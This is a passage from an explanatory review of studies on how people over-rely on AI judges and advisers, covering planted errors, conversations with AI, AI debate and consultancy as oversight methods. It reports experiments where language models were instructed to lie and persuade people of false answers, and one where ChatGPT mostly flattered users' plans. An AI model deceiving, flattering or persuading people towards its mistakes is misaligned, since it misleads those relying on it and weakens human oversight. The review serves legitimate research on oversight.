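People's final answers moved towards the AI's mistakes even when they had judged first, so Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third person or a committee should settle disagreements. They did not test this arrangement. In the earlier example of 100 essays, the reviewer and the AI judge agreed on 50 and were both right on 45 of those. The third person or committee would have to settle the other 50, on which the AI was right 35 times.

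If a third person decides those 50 essays, the total number of correct verdicts is 45 plus however many that person gets right. The AI alone would get 80 right, so to beat it the third person must be right on more than 35 of the 50, or 70%. They would probably need more expertise or more time than the first reviewer had. They would also never see the five essays that the AI and the first reviewer both got wrong. To limit anchoring, the team could hide which verdict came from the AI, or ask the third person to judge each essay before reading either verdict.

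Collecting independent human verdicts on only a sample of cases takes less work. *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025) tests a method in which people first label about 10% of the cases without seeing any AI labels. These labels are used to choose a confidence threshold for a panel of models, and people then label only the remaining cases where the models are unsure or disagree. In a test on ratings of search engines' clarifying questions, using GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and two other models, the method reduced human work by 24% to 45% with little loss of quality. The human labels predated these models, so anchoring could not have inflated their agreement with the models' labels.

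### Planting errors to check attention

If a team can only have reviewers judge after seeing the AI's verdict, it could at least warn them that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. But people in the DeepMind study were also warned and still over-relied on the AI's reasons and verdicts.

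Dietz and colleagues suggest planting errors, such as randomly reversed labels, to check whether reviewers are paying attention, and rewarding those who catch them. They took the idea from tests of vigilance in security work, and they give no evidence that it makes reviewers of AI labels more accurate.

Planted errors could also help estimate how many real errors go unnoticed. Suppose a team plants 20 wrong verdicts, and a reviewer catches 14 (70%) of them along with 35 real errors. If the real errors are equally easy to spot, there were about 35/0.7, or 50, and 15 went unnoticed. But if the reviewer catches only 35% of real errors, there were about 100, and 65 went unnoticed.

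Randomly reversed labels are likely to be easier to spot than an AI judge's own mistakes, which tend to look plausible. Reviewers can pass easy checks and still follow the AI on harder cases, as an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows. It used questions with clear answers, rather than planted errors, to check that people understood the task. People failed about 12% of these questions, and seeing GPT-4's suggestions made no significant difference to that rate, even though it greatly changed their other answers.

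Better planted errors would be verdicts that the AI judge actually got wrong, on cases that experts have since settled. The answer about mortgage rates, marked as accurate, would be a harder and more useful test than a blank page marked as excellent. The team should also count how many correct verdicts reviewers overturn, because people who expect traps may start to see mistakes that aren't there.

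## Questioning the AI in conversation

A reviewer who suspects that an AI judge's verdict is wrong has to decide whether to overrule it, and asking the judge is often the quickest way to settle the doubt. Most experiments on such conversations concern AI advice in general, and they suggest that talking with an AI makes people more likely to follow it. Whether the conversation also helps them tell good advice from bad seems to depend on how sure they were of their own answer beforehand.

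### Asking for the reasons behind a loan decision

He and colleagues had 306 people decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using details such as income, loan amount and credit history. People first decided alone, then saw a prediction and decided again. The prediction came from a statistical model, not a language model, and it was right on seven of the ten applicants. One group saw nothing else. The other four could also explore the reasons for the prediction:

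- The dashboard had a tab for each of five kinds of explanation, such as which details mattered most, or the smallest change to the profile that would reverse the prediction.
- The scripted chat offered the same explanations, but people got them by choosing questions from a menu.
- The adaptive chat also steered people towards the three details that they had named as most important to their own first decision.
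- The agent, built on GPT-4, let people type any question and used the same explanations to answer it.

The table gives the average results for each group. A higher RAIR means people accepted more of the AI's corrections, and a higher RSR means they kept more of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong.

| What people had | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
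| Dashboard | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Adaptive chat | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| GPT-4 agent | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group scored below the 70% that people would have reached by accepting every prediction. But RSR was significantly lower in all four groups that had explanations, and lower with the agent than with the dashboard.

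Accuracy barely changed because people accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and more of its mistakes. Those who saw only the prediction agreed with the AI on 7.4 of the ten applicants and got 6.2 right, on average, so they accepted about 5.3 of its seven correct predictions and 2.1 of its three mistakes. With the agent, people accepted about 6.1 correct predictions and 2.8 mistakes, an increase of 0.8 and 0.7. Using the agent took them an extra 40 minutes.

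By the break-even formula, a person improves on the AI only if the AI is right in less than RSR / (RSR + 1 − RAIR) of their disagreements. Using the averages, this limit is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.65), or about 47%, with the prediction alone, 37% with the dashboard and 17% with the agent. Nobody would use an AI that was wrong in five out of six disagreements, so at these rates people who talked to the agent would in practice make the AI's answers worse.

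RAIR and RSR also add up to less than 1 in every group, which means that people switched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The choice of applicants may partly explain this. The model was highly confident in two of its three mistakes, so its explanations for those probably looked as decisive as the ones for its correct predictions. The averages imply that each person disagreed with the AI on only about three applicants, so individual values of RAIR and RSR are very rough. The break-even figures are therefore only an illustration.

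Most of the fall in RSR occurred when participants received explanations of any kind, and replacing the dashboard with a scripted chat lowered it little further. RSR was lowest in the agent group, but this result is the least certain because the researchers added that group later, outside their registered plan. The experiment gives good evidence that explanations increased over-reliance, and weaker evidence that free conversation increased it further.

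*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, a later paper by Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment in which 57 people checked alerts about attacks on drones. Its averages, standard deviations and test statistics for reliance are identical to those in the loan experiment, despite the different task and number of people. One test statistic has the same value even though it compared five groups in the loan experiment and three in this one. Without an explanation for the match, the paper can't count as independent evidence.

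### An adviser that argues for right and wrong answers

In the loan experiment, people could ask about a prediction, but nobody argued with them. In the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, the adviser argued for an assigned answer in each of five conversations, and every question had two options. In one question, somebody in a canoe takes a rock out of the boat and puts it into the swimming pool, and people have to say whether the water level rises or falls. (It falls, because a rock in a floating canoe displaces its own weight in water, whereas a sunken rock displaces only its own volume.)

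In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 talked 42% of students out of a confident, correct answer on the fifth question, compared with 17% for a bare hint. On the first four questions, the adviser or hint had been either right every time or wrong every time. About half of the students were told the correct answer after each question. The table shows how the results on the fifth question depended on the AI's record and on this feedback.

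| The AI's first four answers | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to be much more careful with a bad adviser. Without feedback, even after four conversations in which the bad adviser was wrong every time, they followed it in the fifth at least as often as they followed the good one (48% versus 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

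Feedback also had a drawback, since a good record made the adviser's first mistake more persuasive. This matters for AI judges, which usually have good records. Reviewers who learn that an AI judge was right on the last twenty cases have good reason to follow it on the next one, but they haven't learned which kinds of case it gets wrong. Feedback that listed the judge's record separately for, say, factual claims and writing style might help them more, though none of the four experiments tested this.

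Even clear feedback had a limited effect when people were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, all 123 students received feedback, and the fifth conversation was about a question on which they had little confidence. An adviser that had been right on the first four questions persuaded 95% of them, and one that had been wrong on all four still persuaded 61%. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Many students followed the second adviser even though students had just rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

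An AI doesn't seem to need a good track record for people to believe it. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with. Human advisers with the same task persuaded 50%.

### When conversation favours the right answer

The same experiments also contain the best argument for letting people question an AI. In the first two, true claims persuaded more students than false ones in the first conversation, and results from the third suggest that the conversation itself may have caused this difference. Among students who received no feedback, the adviser won 81% of disagreements over the first four questions when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. For bare hints, the figures were 25% when true and 32% when false.

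In the terms used for the loan experiment, conversation gave a RAIR of 0.81 and an RSR of 0.52, while hints gave 0.25 and 0.68. A sum above 1 means that students could tell good advice from bad. The sum was 1.33 for conversation and 0.93 for hints, so only the students who had a conversation could do this. At those rates, these students would do better than both the AI and their own first answers if the AI was right in 37% to 73% of disagreements.

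Conversation would also have a large advantage over hints if the AI was usually right. If it was right in 80% of disagreements, for example, students would finish with the right answer in 75% of them after a conversation but only 34% after a hint, because they ignored most of the good hints. Accepting the AI's answer every time would give 80%. A team whose reviewers ignore the AI's verdicts could therefore gain accuracy by letting them discuss those verdicts with the AI, even though they would also accept more of its mistakes.

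This advantage for the truth was not consistent. In the third experiment it hardly appeared in the very first conversation, where true claims won 65% of disagreements and false ones 59%, and it grew over the next three. When the researchers combined all four experiments, they found that it depended strongly on people's confidence in their first answer:

| Confidence in first answer | Persuaded when the AI was right | Persuaded when the AI was wrong |
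|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

(These are estimates from a statistical model, not counts.)

People who were half sure followed the AI whether it was right or wrong. People who were very sure resisted false claims more often, yet gave up their own mistakes almost as readily as everyone else. But confidence is a poor guide to who knows the subject, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who described themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, which fits the earlier results on cognitive forcing.

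If an evaluation team sends reviewers the cases on which the AI judge is unsure, the reviewers will often be unsure too, and conversation with the judge seems to help least in those cases. It may help more when a specialist notices a definite mistake in their own field. For example, an economist might notice a mistake about mortgage rates because they know that bond purchases tend to lower them.

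### How an ordinary AI judge differs from a persuader

The adviser in these experiments had extreme instructions. It was told that its only goal was to make people choose the assigned answer, that it was allowed to lie, and that it should build rapport. It argued for a false answer about half the time, even when the underlying model could have given the right one. An ordinary AI judge, which has no such instructions, explains a verdict it reached itself and may admit a mistake when somebody points one out.

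So the persuasion rates are probably higher than an AI judge would achieve. But an ordinary AI judge's mistakes might be harder to notice than an assigned falsehood, because they were plausible enough for the model to produce without being told to. The students also earned nothing for being right, whereas a professional reviewer may have a reputation to protect.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested an adviser that had no instructions to persuade. People decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People found ChatGPT far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to it, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These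 differences could be due to chance.

Because a donation has no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT would have led people into mistakes, but it does show that people can be impressed by an AI without acting differently. One reason may be that ChatGPT mostly affirmed people's plans, doing so in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The amounts it suggested averaged about £37, but when the researchers asked it directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. An AI's advice in conversation can therefore differ from its one-shot answer, which is a more serious problem when a person disputes an AI judge's verdict.

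### Why questions can leave a mistake in place

He and colleagues suggest that the chats in their study gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand how something works in much more detail than they do. For example, someone may think they understand a bicycle until they try to draw the chain and pedals. Similarly, a reviewer who has read several clear explanations of a verdict may feel that they have checked it when they haven't.

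The loan experiment did not test this idea directly, but some of its results are consistent with it. People who talked to the agent were the worst at naming the details that had most influenced the model, although they had spent the most time on the explanations. Across the groups with explanations, people who could name those details were more accurate, but people who thought they understood them better were not. Those who could name the details may have been more accurate partly because they followed the AI more often, and the AI was more accurate than they were.

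Conversation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' average confidence on the questions they were least sure of rose from 21% to 76% after a conversation, while their accuracy on those questions went from 51% to 47%. A reviewer's increased confidence after talking to an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is correct.

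A simple check would be to ask reviewers to explain the verdict in their own words, without looking at the chat, before they confirm it. If they can't say what evidence supports it, they may notice that they haven't really checked it. Neither study tried this, so it is only a suggestion.

A second explanation is that language models can give fluent reasons for either answer. In the canoe question, an adviser could argue that the rock now takes up space in the pool, so the water must rise. This sounds sensible but leaves out the water that the rock displaced while it was in the boat. To resist the argument, a student has to find what is missing from it, which is much harder than following it.

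Arguing for something false seems to be harder for people than for language models. In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of people in the final conversation when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. They did especially badly when defending a false answer they had rejected earlier. The figures for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%, a difference of borderline significance. An AI may therefore mislead listeners who expect a weak case to sound weak.

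The adviser's arguments contained some clues to whether its answer was true. When it argued for true answers, it used calculations and general principles more often and made false statements in 7% of conversations, compared with 94% when it argued for false answers. But a student who didn't know the subject had no easy way to recognise a false statement. Students who received a compliment in the adviser's first message were also more likely to be persuaded, but the researchers did not assign compliments at random, so it's unclear whether the compliments caused the difference.

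Written reasons can have a similar effect without any conversation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 84% of the AI's correct predictions and recovered from 16% of its wrong ones. People who saw the AI's probabilities instead agreed with 76% and recovered from 38%. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and the paper reports these figures only descriptively, but they suggest that some of the harm in a chat may come from the reasons themselves and would remain without the chat.

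The third explanation is that people may ask questions that don't reveal the mistake. In the loan experiment, the 61 people with the agent sent 1,946 messages, or about three per applicant. Around 40% were based on the five questions that the tool suggested. Others were greetings or requests for another opinion, such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" The suggested questions are about how the model reached its prediction, and each has a sensible answer whether or not the prediction is right. For example, an applicant's credit history may have been the most important detail in either a correct or a wrong prediction.

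The bond example shows how this could happen with an AI judge. A reader who asks GPT-4 why it preferred the second chatbot will probably be told, correctly, that the chatbot's answer was clear and covered interest rates, inflation and employment. If the reader asks whether the answer gave the three examples the user requested, the reply will again be true and reassuring. Only a question about the direction of mortgage rates would address the mistake, and a reader who doesn't suspect that claim has no reason to ask about it.

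One way around this is to have the AI judge list every factual claim in the work, with a source for each, so that the reader doesn't have to guess where the mistake is. That would take longer than asking a general question, and the AI might leave out the claim that matters, but the reader would at least have something to check outside the conversation.

### When the AI asks the questions

Many AI assistants now ask people questions before answering. Before marking an essay, an AI judge might ask a teacher whether spelling should count. Such questions can improve the answer by revealing what the person wants. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the questions also change how carefully people read the answer.

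In the experiment, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one plan that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement. In the smart lock case, the buyer needed the lock within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a self-installed lock that matched their answer but took two weeks to arrive.

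| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions raised acceptance of good and bad plans by similar amounts, 15 and 13 percentage points. People who answered them felt better understood by the assistant and saw less need to double-check its plans. Their trust in it was no higher, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in their behaviour.

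People accepted 60% of plans with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was in a part it hadn't asked about. They may have felt that the discussion had already settled the matter. But the parts the assistant asked about also matched people's stated preferences, which could have made them more appealing, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

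The result does not directly measure over-reliance on an AI judge, since some people reasonably rejected correct plans because they preferred something else. But it raises a concern about interactive evaluation. A teacher who answers an AI judge's question about how to treat spelling may check its verdicts on spelling less carefully than its other verdicts. The team could have another person or a separate tool check the spelling verdicts.

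A small pilot for the study also suggests that factual mistakes are especially hard to catch. Of 21 people who each saw one plan that broke a requirement and another that misreported its source, six noticed the broken requirement and one noticed the factual error. People could find the broken requirement by comparing the plan with a short list on the screen, but they had to open the source to find the factual error. Reviewers of AI verdicts often have to check sources in the same way.

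### Conversations that focus on the disagreement

If general questions don't reveal the mistake, directing the conversation to the point on which the person and the AI disagree might help. The adaptive chat in the loan experiment was designed to do this. If someone rejected an applicant because of a low income but the AI approved the loan, the chat would draw attention to income and let the person see how much it had affected the prediction.

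This produced the highest accuracy on initial disagreements, 55%, compared with 52% for the scripted chat and 46% for the prediction alone, but none of the differences was statistically significant. People followed the AI slightly less than with the scripted chat, whether the AI was right or wrong, and finished seven minutes sooner on average. The experiment gives little evidence for the idea, though the idea may still be sound. The chat compared people's reasons with the model's, and a difference in reasons may not show whose answer is correct.

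Pointing out a disagreement without explaining it seems to achieve even less. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment where people saw separate assessments an AI had made from different kinds of information. People followed the AI more when the assessments agreed, but conflicts between them did not change people's decisions, even though the conflicts helped indicate when the AI was wrong. The paper suggests that people may not have known how to interpret the conflicts.

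Tsuchiya and Baba found a different response when people saw predictions from three AI advisers. People kept more of their own correct answers when the advisers disagreed with each other, and accepted more correct advice when the advisers were unanimous. When people initially disagreed with the advice, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two situations. Disagreement among the advisers made people more cautious, but caution helps only if they can work out who is right.

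Some other designs have done better. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which an AI turned its explanations into questions. People judged whether arguments were logically sound more accurately when the AI asked these questions than when it told them the reason. The AI asked these questions alongside the claim people had to assess, whereas the smart lock questions came before the plan and concerned only people's preferences. An AI judge could do something similar by asking, "According to the answer, mortgage rates rise when the Fed buys bonds. Would extra demand for bonds push interest rates up or down?"

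They also cite work by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people reject wrong answers from a language model, while explanations made people rely on it more. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. If an AI judge gives sources with its verdict, reviewers may use the chat less, which does no harm if they read the sources instead. In another experiment they describe, people relied less on answers that expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure." That would help only if the model expressed more doubt when it was wrong.

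A promising design for AI judges would combine these ideas with the quotes that helped people in the Google DeepMind study. The reviewer would first record a verdict and mark the claim they doubt. The AI judge would then have to quote a source on that claim, and the reviewer would read the passage before seeing the AI's interpretation. Comparing these reviewers with a second group given the same quotes but no chat would show whether the conversation itself helped.

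## Hearing one AI adviser or two opposed ones

A person who questions an AI judge usually has to suspect a mistake before they can ask about it. A second AI assigned to find mistakes might remove that need. Researchers have tested this idea by comparing two arrangements. In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and a person decides whether to believe it. In debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Most of these experiments used reading or factual questions, so they concern AI advice in general.

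### How the two procedures work

A consultancy has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a question with two possible answers and assign one to the adviser at random, so it argues for the truth about half the time.
2. The adviser makes its case, usually with quotes from a source that the person can't read.
3. The person asks a question, and the adviser replies in whatever way best supports its assigned answer. They repeat this for a few rounds.
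4. The person chooses an answer and says how confident they are.

In a debate, each of two advisers gets a different answer to defend. Each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, then criticises the other's arguments and defends its own. The person only reads the debate or, in some versions, can also comment between rounds.

Suppose a consultant has to argue that the chatbot's answer about bond purchases is accurate. The consultant can quote true passages about interest rates and employment and never mention mortgages. A reader who doesn't think to ask about mortgages will see nothing wrong. In a debate, the opponent would have good reason to quote a passage showing that mortgage rates fell, so the reader would learn of the mistake without having to suspect it first.

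An answer also becomes more believable when an opponent has looked for evidence against it and found none. If a consultant working alone offers no such evidence, the reader can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Their argument depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Debate could fail if the honest debater misses the decisive evidence, or if the person can't recognise a good refutation.

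### Whether people's questions improve a debate

The most direct test of human questioning is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). People answered questions about science fiction stories that only the advisers could read. One question was about how a narrator regards a man who claims to come from another planet. An adviser argued that the narrator did not see him as a hero, and quoted the line "I wasn't buying it".

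The advisers were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts and the researchers' software picked the one most likely to persuade. A simple program checked every quote and marked it as verified only if it matched the story word for word. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, and a consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so people read about the same amount in both.

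The researchers trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. Each then received 47 questions, with no feedback on their answers, and together they made 953 judgements. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Without advisers they were right 60% of the time, but this is only a rough baseline because it comes from a separate run with 24 other questions.

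Both procedures had a "static" version, in which people read a finished transcript, and an "interactive" version, in which they took part.

| Version | Who questioned the advisers |
|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody |
| Interactive debate | The person deciding |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Interactive consultancy | The person deciding |

Accuracy was identical in the two versions of debate. This surprised the researchers, since people could have used their questions to direct the debaters to whatever they were most unsure about. One likely reason is that the opposing debater had read the story and was already asking the useful questions. But with about 240 judgements per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, such as a difference of five percentage points.

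In the static version of consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, so comparing the two versions tests whether it matters who asks the questions. The researchers saw no significant difference. Both versions included questioning, so the experiment can't show whether questioning a single adviser is better than just reading its argument.

Questioning a single adviser was a poor substitute for hearing two opposed ones. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy in both the static and interactive versions, although the difference between the interactive versions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Across seven earlier rounds of testing and the final one, accuracy with static debate ranged from 86% to 92%, and debate beat consultancy every time the researchers compared them.

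### Why people still made mistakes

Khan and colleagues read the transcript behind every wrong decision. In 74% of the mistakes in consultancy, the person had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. People often asked for evidence on the other side, but the consultant answered with quotes that seemed to support its own case. Only 14% of the mistakes came from people who agreed with a consultant that had offered no plausible evidence, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical would probably not have prevented most of them.

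In debate, the most common problem was that the honest debater chose poor quotes, which happened in 67% of the mistakes. Often the debater left out a line from the story that would have settled the question. In a quarter of the mistakes, the person misread the debate or overlooked important evidence. Debaters failed to address a question from the person in only 5% of the mistakes, which is another sign that people's questions were not what limited accuracy.

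A second opinion could help more than a chance to ask questions. When the researchers combined the decisions of up to six people, giving confident decisions more weight, accuracy with debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each person had read a separately generated debate, so part of this gain may have come from the honest debater having several chances to find the right quote. A team could test the cheaper option of running the debate again for the same reviewer.

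People's confidence also helped identify doubtful decisions. In static debates, people were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their decisions, and 94% of those were right. By subtraction, they were right on roughly 77% of the rest, and a team could send those decisions to a second person.

### When people argue instead of models

The advantage of debate seems to depend on how skilled the advisers are. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of stories but had people do most of the arguing. The 19 participants all worked at New York University during the study and took turns as advisers and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debating team and six were members of the research team.

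In this experiment, people could question the advisers in both debate and consultancy, and they decided when to stop. Each extra round slightly lowered their leaderboard score. Unlike the participants in the 2024 experiment, they learned the correct answer after every session. The researchers also ran sessions with GPT-4 as the adviser.

| Adviser and procedure | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average rounds |
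|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 84% | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| People, consultancy | 74% | 0.17 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4, debate | 78% | 0.16 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 80% | 0.17 | 4.2 |

With human advisers, debate led to more accurate decisions in fewer rounds, and people's confidence matched their accuracy better. They were still overconfident at the top of the scale. When they were at least 95% confident after one of these debates, they were right 88% of the time.

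With GPT-4, adding an opposing adviser made no clear difference. People were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. They often spotted its clumsy lies, but its honest arguments never gave them an equally clear signal. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer fooled people 40% of the time.

A few months later, GPT-4-Turbo with its 16 drafts was good enough to show the difference. Khan and colleagues also tested weaker advisers, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, on human judges. As consultants, these models were less able to mislead people, but people were also less accurate when the models debated. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, more persuasive consultants lowered its accuracy and more persuasive debaters raised it. If this pattern continues, today's much stronger models would make a single adviser riskier and an opponent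 more useful, though these experiments can't confirm that for people.

Michael and colleagues found that judges made some mistakes because they ended the debate too early, which a team could easily prevent. In 25% of the mistakes in debates between people, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after changing their mind. The researchers suggest requiring one more round in both situations. These percentages are rough because they are based on only about 25 mistakes.

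The study was less tightly controlled than the later one. The researchers added consultancy partway through, and the group of participants changed over the months. The human advisers were also unusually good at arguing, so the results are a better guide to very persuasive AI advisers than to the ones available in 2023.

### Claims on which people already have opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. They chose a subject on which many people have strong views, unlike an obscure science fiction story. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 participants in the consultancies held mainstream views about the disease. The others believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

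The advisers were copies of GPT-4o and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. People recorded an answer, then had three rounds with either one adviser or two. They could ask questions in both arrangements, and there were 448 sessions of each.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61% | 60% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

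Always answering "50% sure" would score 0.25, where lower is better. People started slightly above that and ended slightly below it after debate. After consultancy they scored far above it, because they had become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy raised accuracy from 59% to 64% among the sceptics but lowered it from 63% to 56% among people with mainstream views. People with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates. Knowing the scientific consensus in general evidently did little to protect people from a well-argued falsehood about a particular claim.

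The comparison probably makes debate look better than it is. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 participants for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then, those participants had also had practice. Both groups began with similar accuracy and Brier scores, so the chosen participants didn't seem to know more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

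### When a single adviser is usually right

In all three experiments, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. This keeps people from doing well by always agreeing, and it shows what a dishonest adviser could do. But nobody would use an AI judge that was right only half the time, so the experiments provide little direct evidence on whether a team with a good AI judge needs a second one.

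The COVID-19 results allow a rough estimate. People finished with the right answer in 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. If they responded in the same way to a consultant that was right in a share c of cases, their accuracy would be:

0.84 × c + 0.37 × (1 − c)

When c is about 0.7, this equals the 70% that people achieved with debate. A single adviser that was right more than 70% of the time would therefore have helped these people more than a debate, even though they would have believed many of its mistakes. If it was right 80% of the time, for example, they would reach about 75%, or 80% if they accepted its verdict without conversation.

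The same calculation gives a threshold of about 86% for the human advisers in the study by Michael and colleagues. People were right in 60% of consultancies where the adviser argued for a falsehood and, assuming half the advisers were honest, in roughly 88% of the others. Debate was more accurate in that study, so a single adviser would have to argue for the correct answer more often to match it.

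These thresholds hold only if people treat a reliable adviser as they treated an unreliable one. They would probably trust a reliable one more, which would help in most cases but hurt when it is wrong. Even so, the estimates suggest using debate only for cases where the AI judge is often wrong, such as the low-confidence verdicts that a team sends to people. The Google DeepMind researchers found no benefit from showing people two opposed outputs on such cases, but those outputs never responded to each other.

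### What a debate needs in order to work

In a survey of the human judges during the 2024 experiment, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that if judges had no way to verify the quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judges would not be able to tell.

The researchers measured this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, more accurate when they could do both, and most accurate when they could only quote. The arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. People checking facts for Google DeepMind also did best with selected quotes and no AI reasoning. A team might therefore consider having two AIs each choose the strongest passages for one side, without adding arguments.

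A debater can still mislead with a matching quote by leaving out the sentence after it. The check is also harder to build when the evidence goes beyond a single story. To settle the claim about mortgage rates, debaters would have to quote economic research, and the team would have to decide which publications count as reliable. In the COVID-19 study, debaters could cite misinformation with a link to its source, which may be one reason accuracy rose by only seven points.

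People in the story experiments could reason well but lacked information. A reviewer of AI verdicts often has the whole essay or proof but too little expertise to judge it. There is less evidence that debate helps in that situation. When Khan and colleagues gave a GPT-4 judge the same information as its GPT-4 debaters, debate was less accurate than simpler methods on nine of ten sets of questions. Debates between GPT-4 debaters also didn't improve the answers of Claude 2, a weaker model. The researchers thought Claude 2 couldn't weigh the arguments well enough. A human beginner might have the same difficulty with a technical dispute.

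Some judgements also have no fact to discover. If the criteria for scoring an essay are vague, a debate between two AIs about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 may only show that both scores are defensible. That could still help a team revising its criteria.

### Letting an AI decide the debate

If human questions add little to a debate, a team might let an AI judge it instead. In the 2024 experiment, AI judges reached 76% accuracy with debate, well below the 88% for people. They also became less accurate when an AI questioned the debaters. On COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o matched people at about 70% accuracy. It reached 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave it a human participant's background and beliefs and told the debaters about them.

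*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, was no more accurate after debate than after consultancy. With its ordinary instructions, Claude began with high accuracy but lost some of it in both formats, because it changed right answers more often than wrong ones. Under another set of instructions, debate helped Claude when its first answer was right and hurt it when that answer was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. People responded differently, as the paper's title indicates, so a team shouldn't use results from AI judges to predict how its human reviewers will do.

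### Several advisers who don't argue

An alternative that takes fewer resources is to show people verdicts from several AIs without any exchange between them. In a study with 348 participants, Tsuchiya and Baba compared one, three and five of their decision-tree advisers. Participants could not question the advisers.

In two of the three tasks, people made better decisions with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy in predicting incomes rose from 71% to 74%, and median accuracy in predicting speed-dating choices rose from 64% to 68%. Five advisers were no better than three. In the third task, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the number of advisers made no significant difference.

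People responded strongly to unanimity. On income predictions, when three advisers agreed with each other and disagreed with the person, people accepted nearly all the good advice (RAIR 0.90) but gave up most of their own correct answers (RSR 0.21). When one of the three dissented, RAIR was 0.46 and RSR was 0.60. Some participants said they treated agreement as evidence, and others said that repeated opinions felt like pressure. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

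Adding a dissenting adviser to guard against over-reliance can also lead people to reject good advice. In the reoffending task with five advisers, people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time when the advisers were unanimous, 38% when one dissented and 21% when they split three to two. With one dissenter, RAIR fell from 0.68 to 0.35 and RSR did not change significantly, so people got fewer of these cases right.

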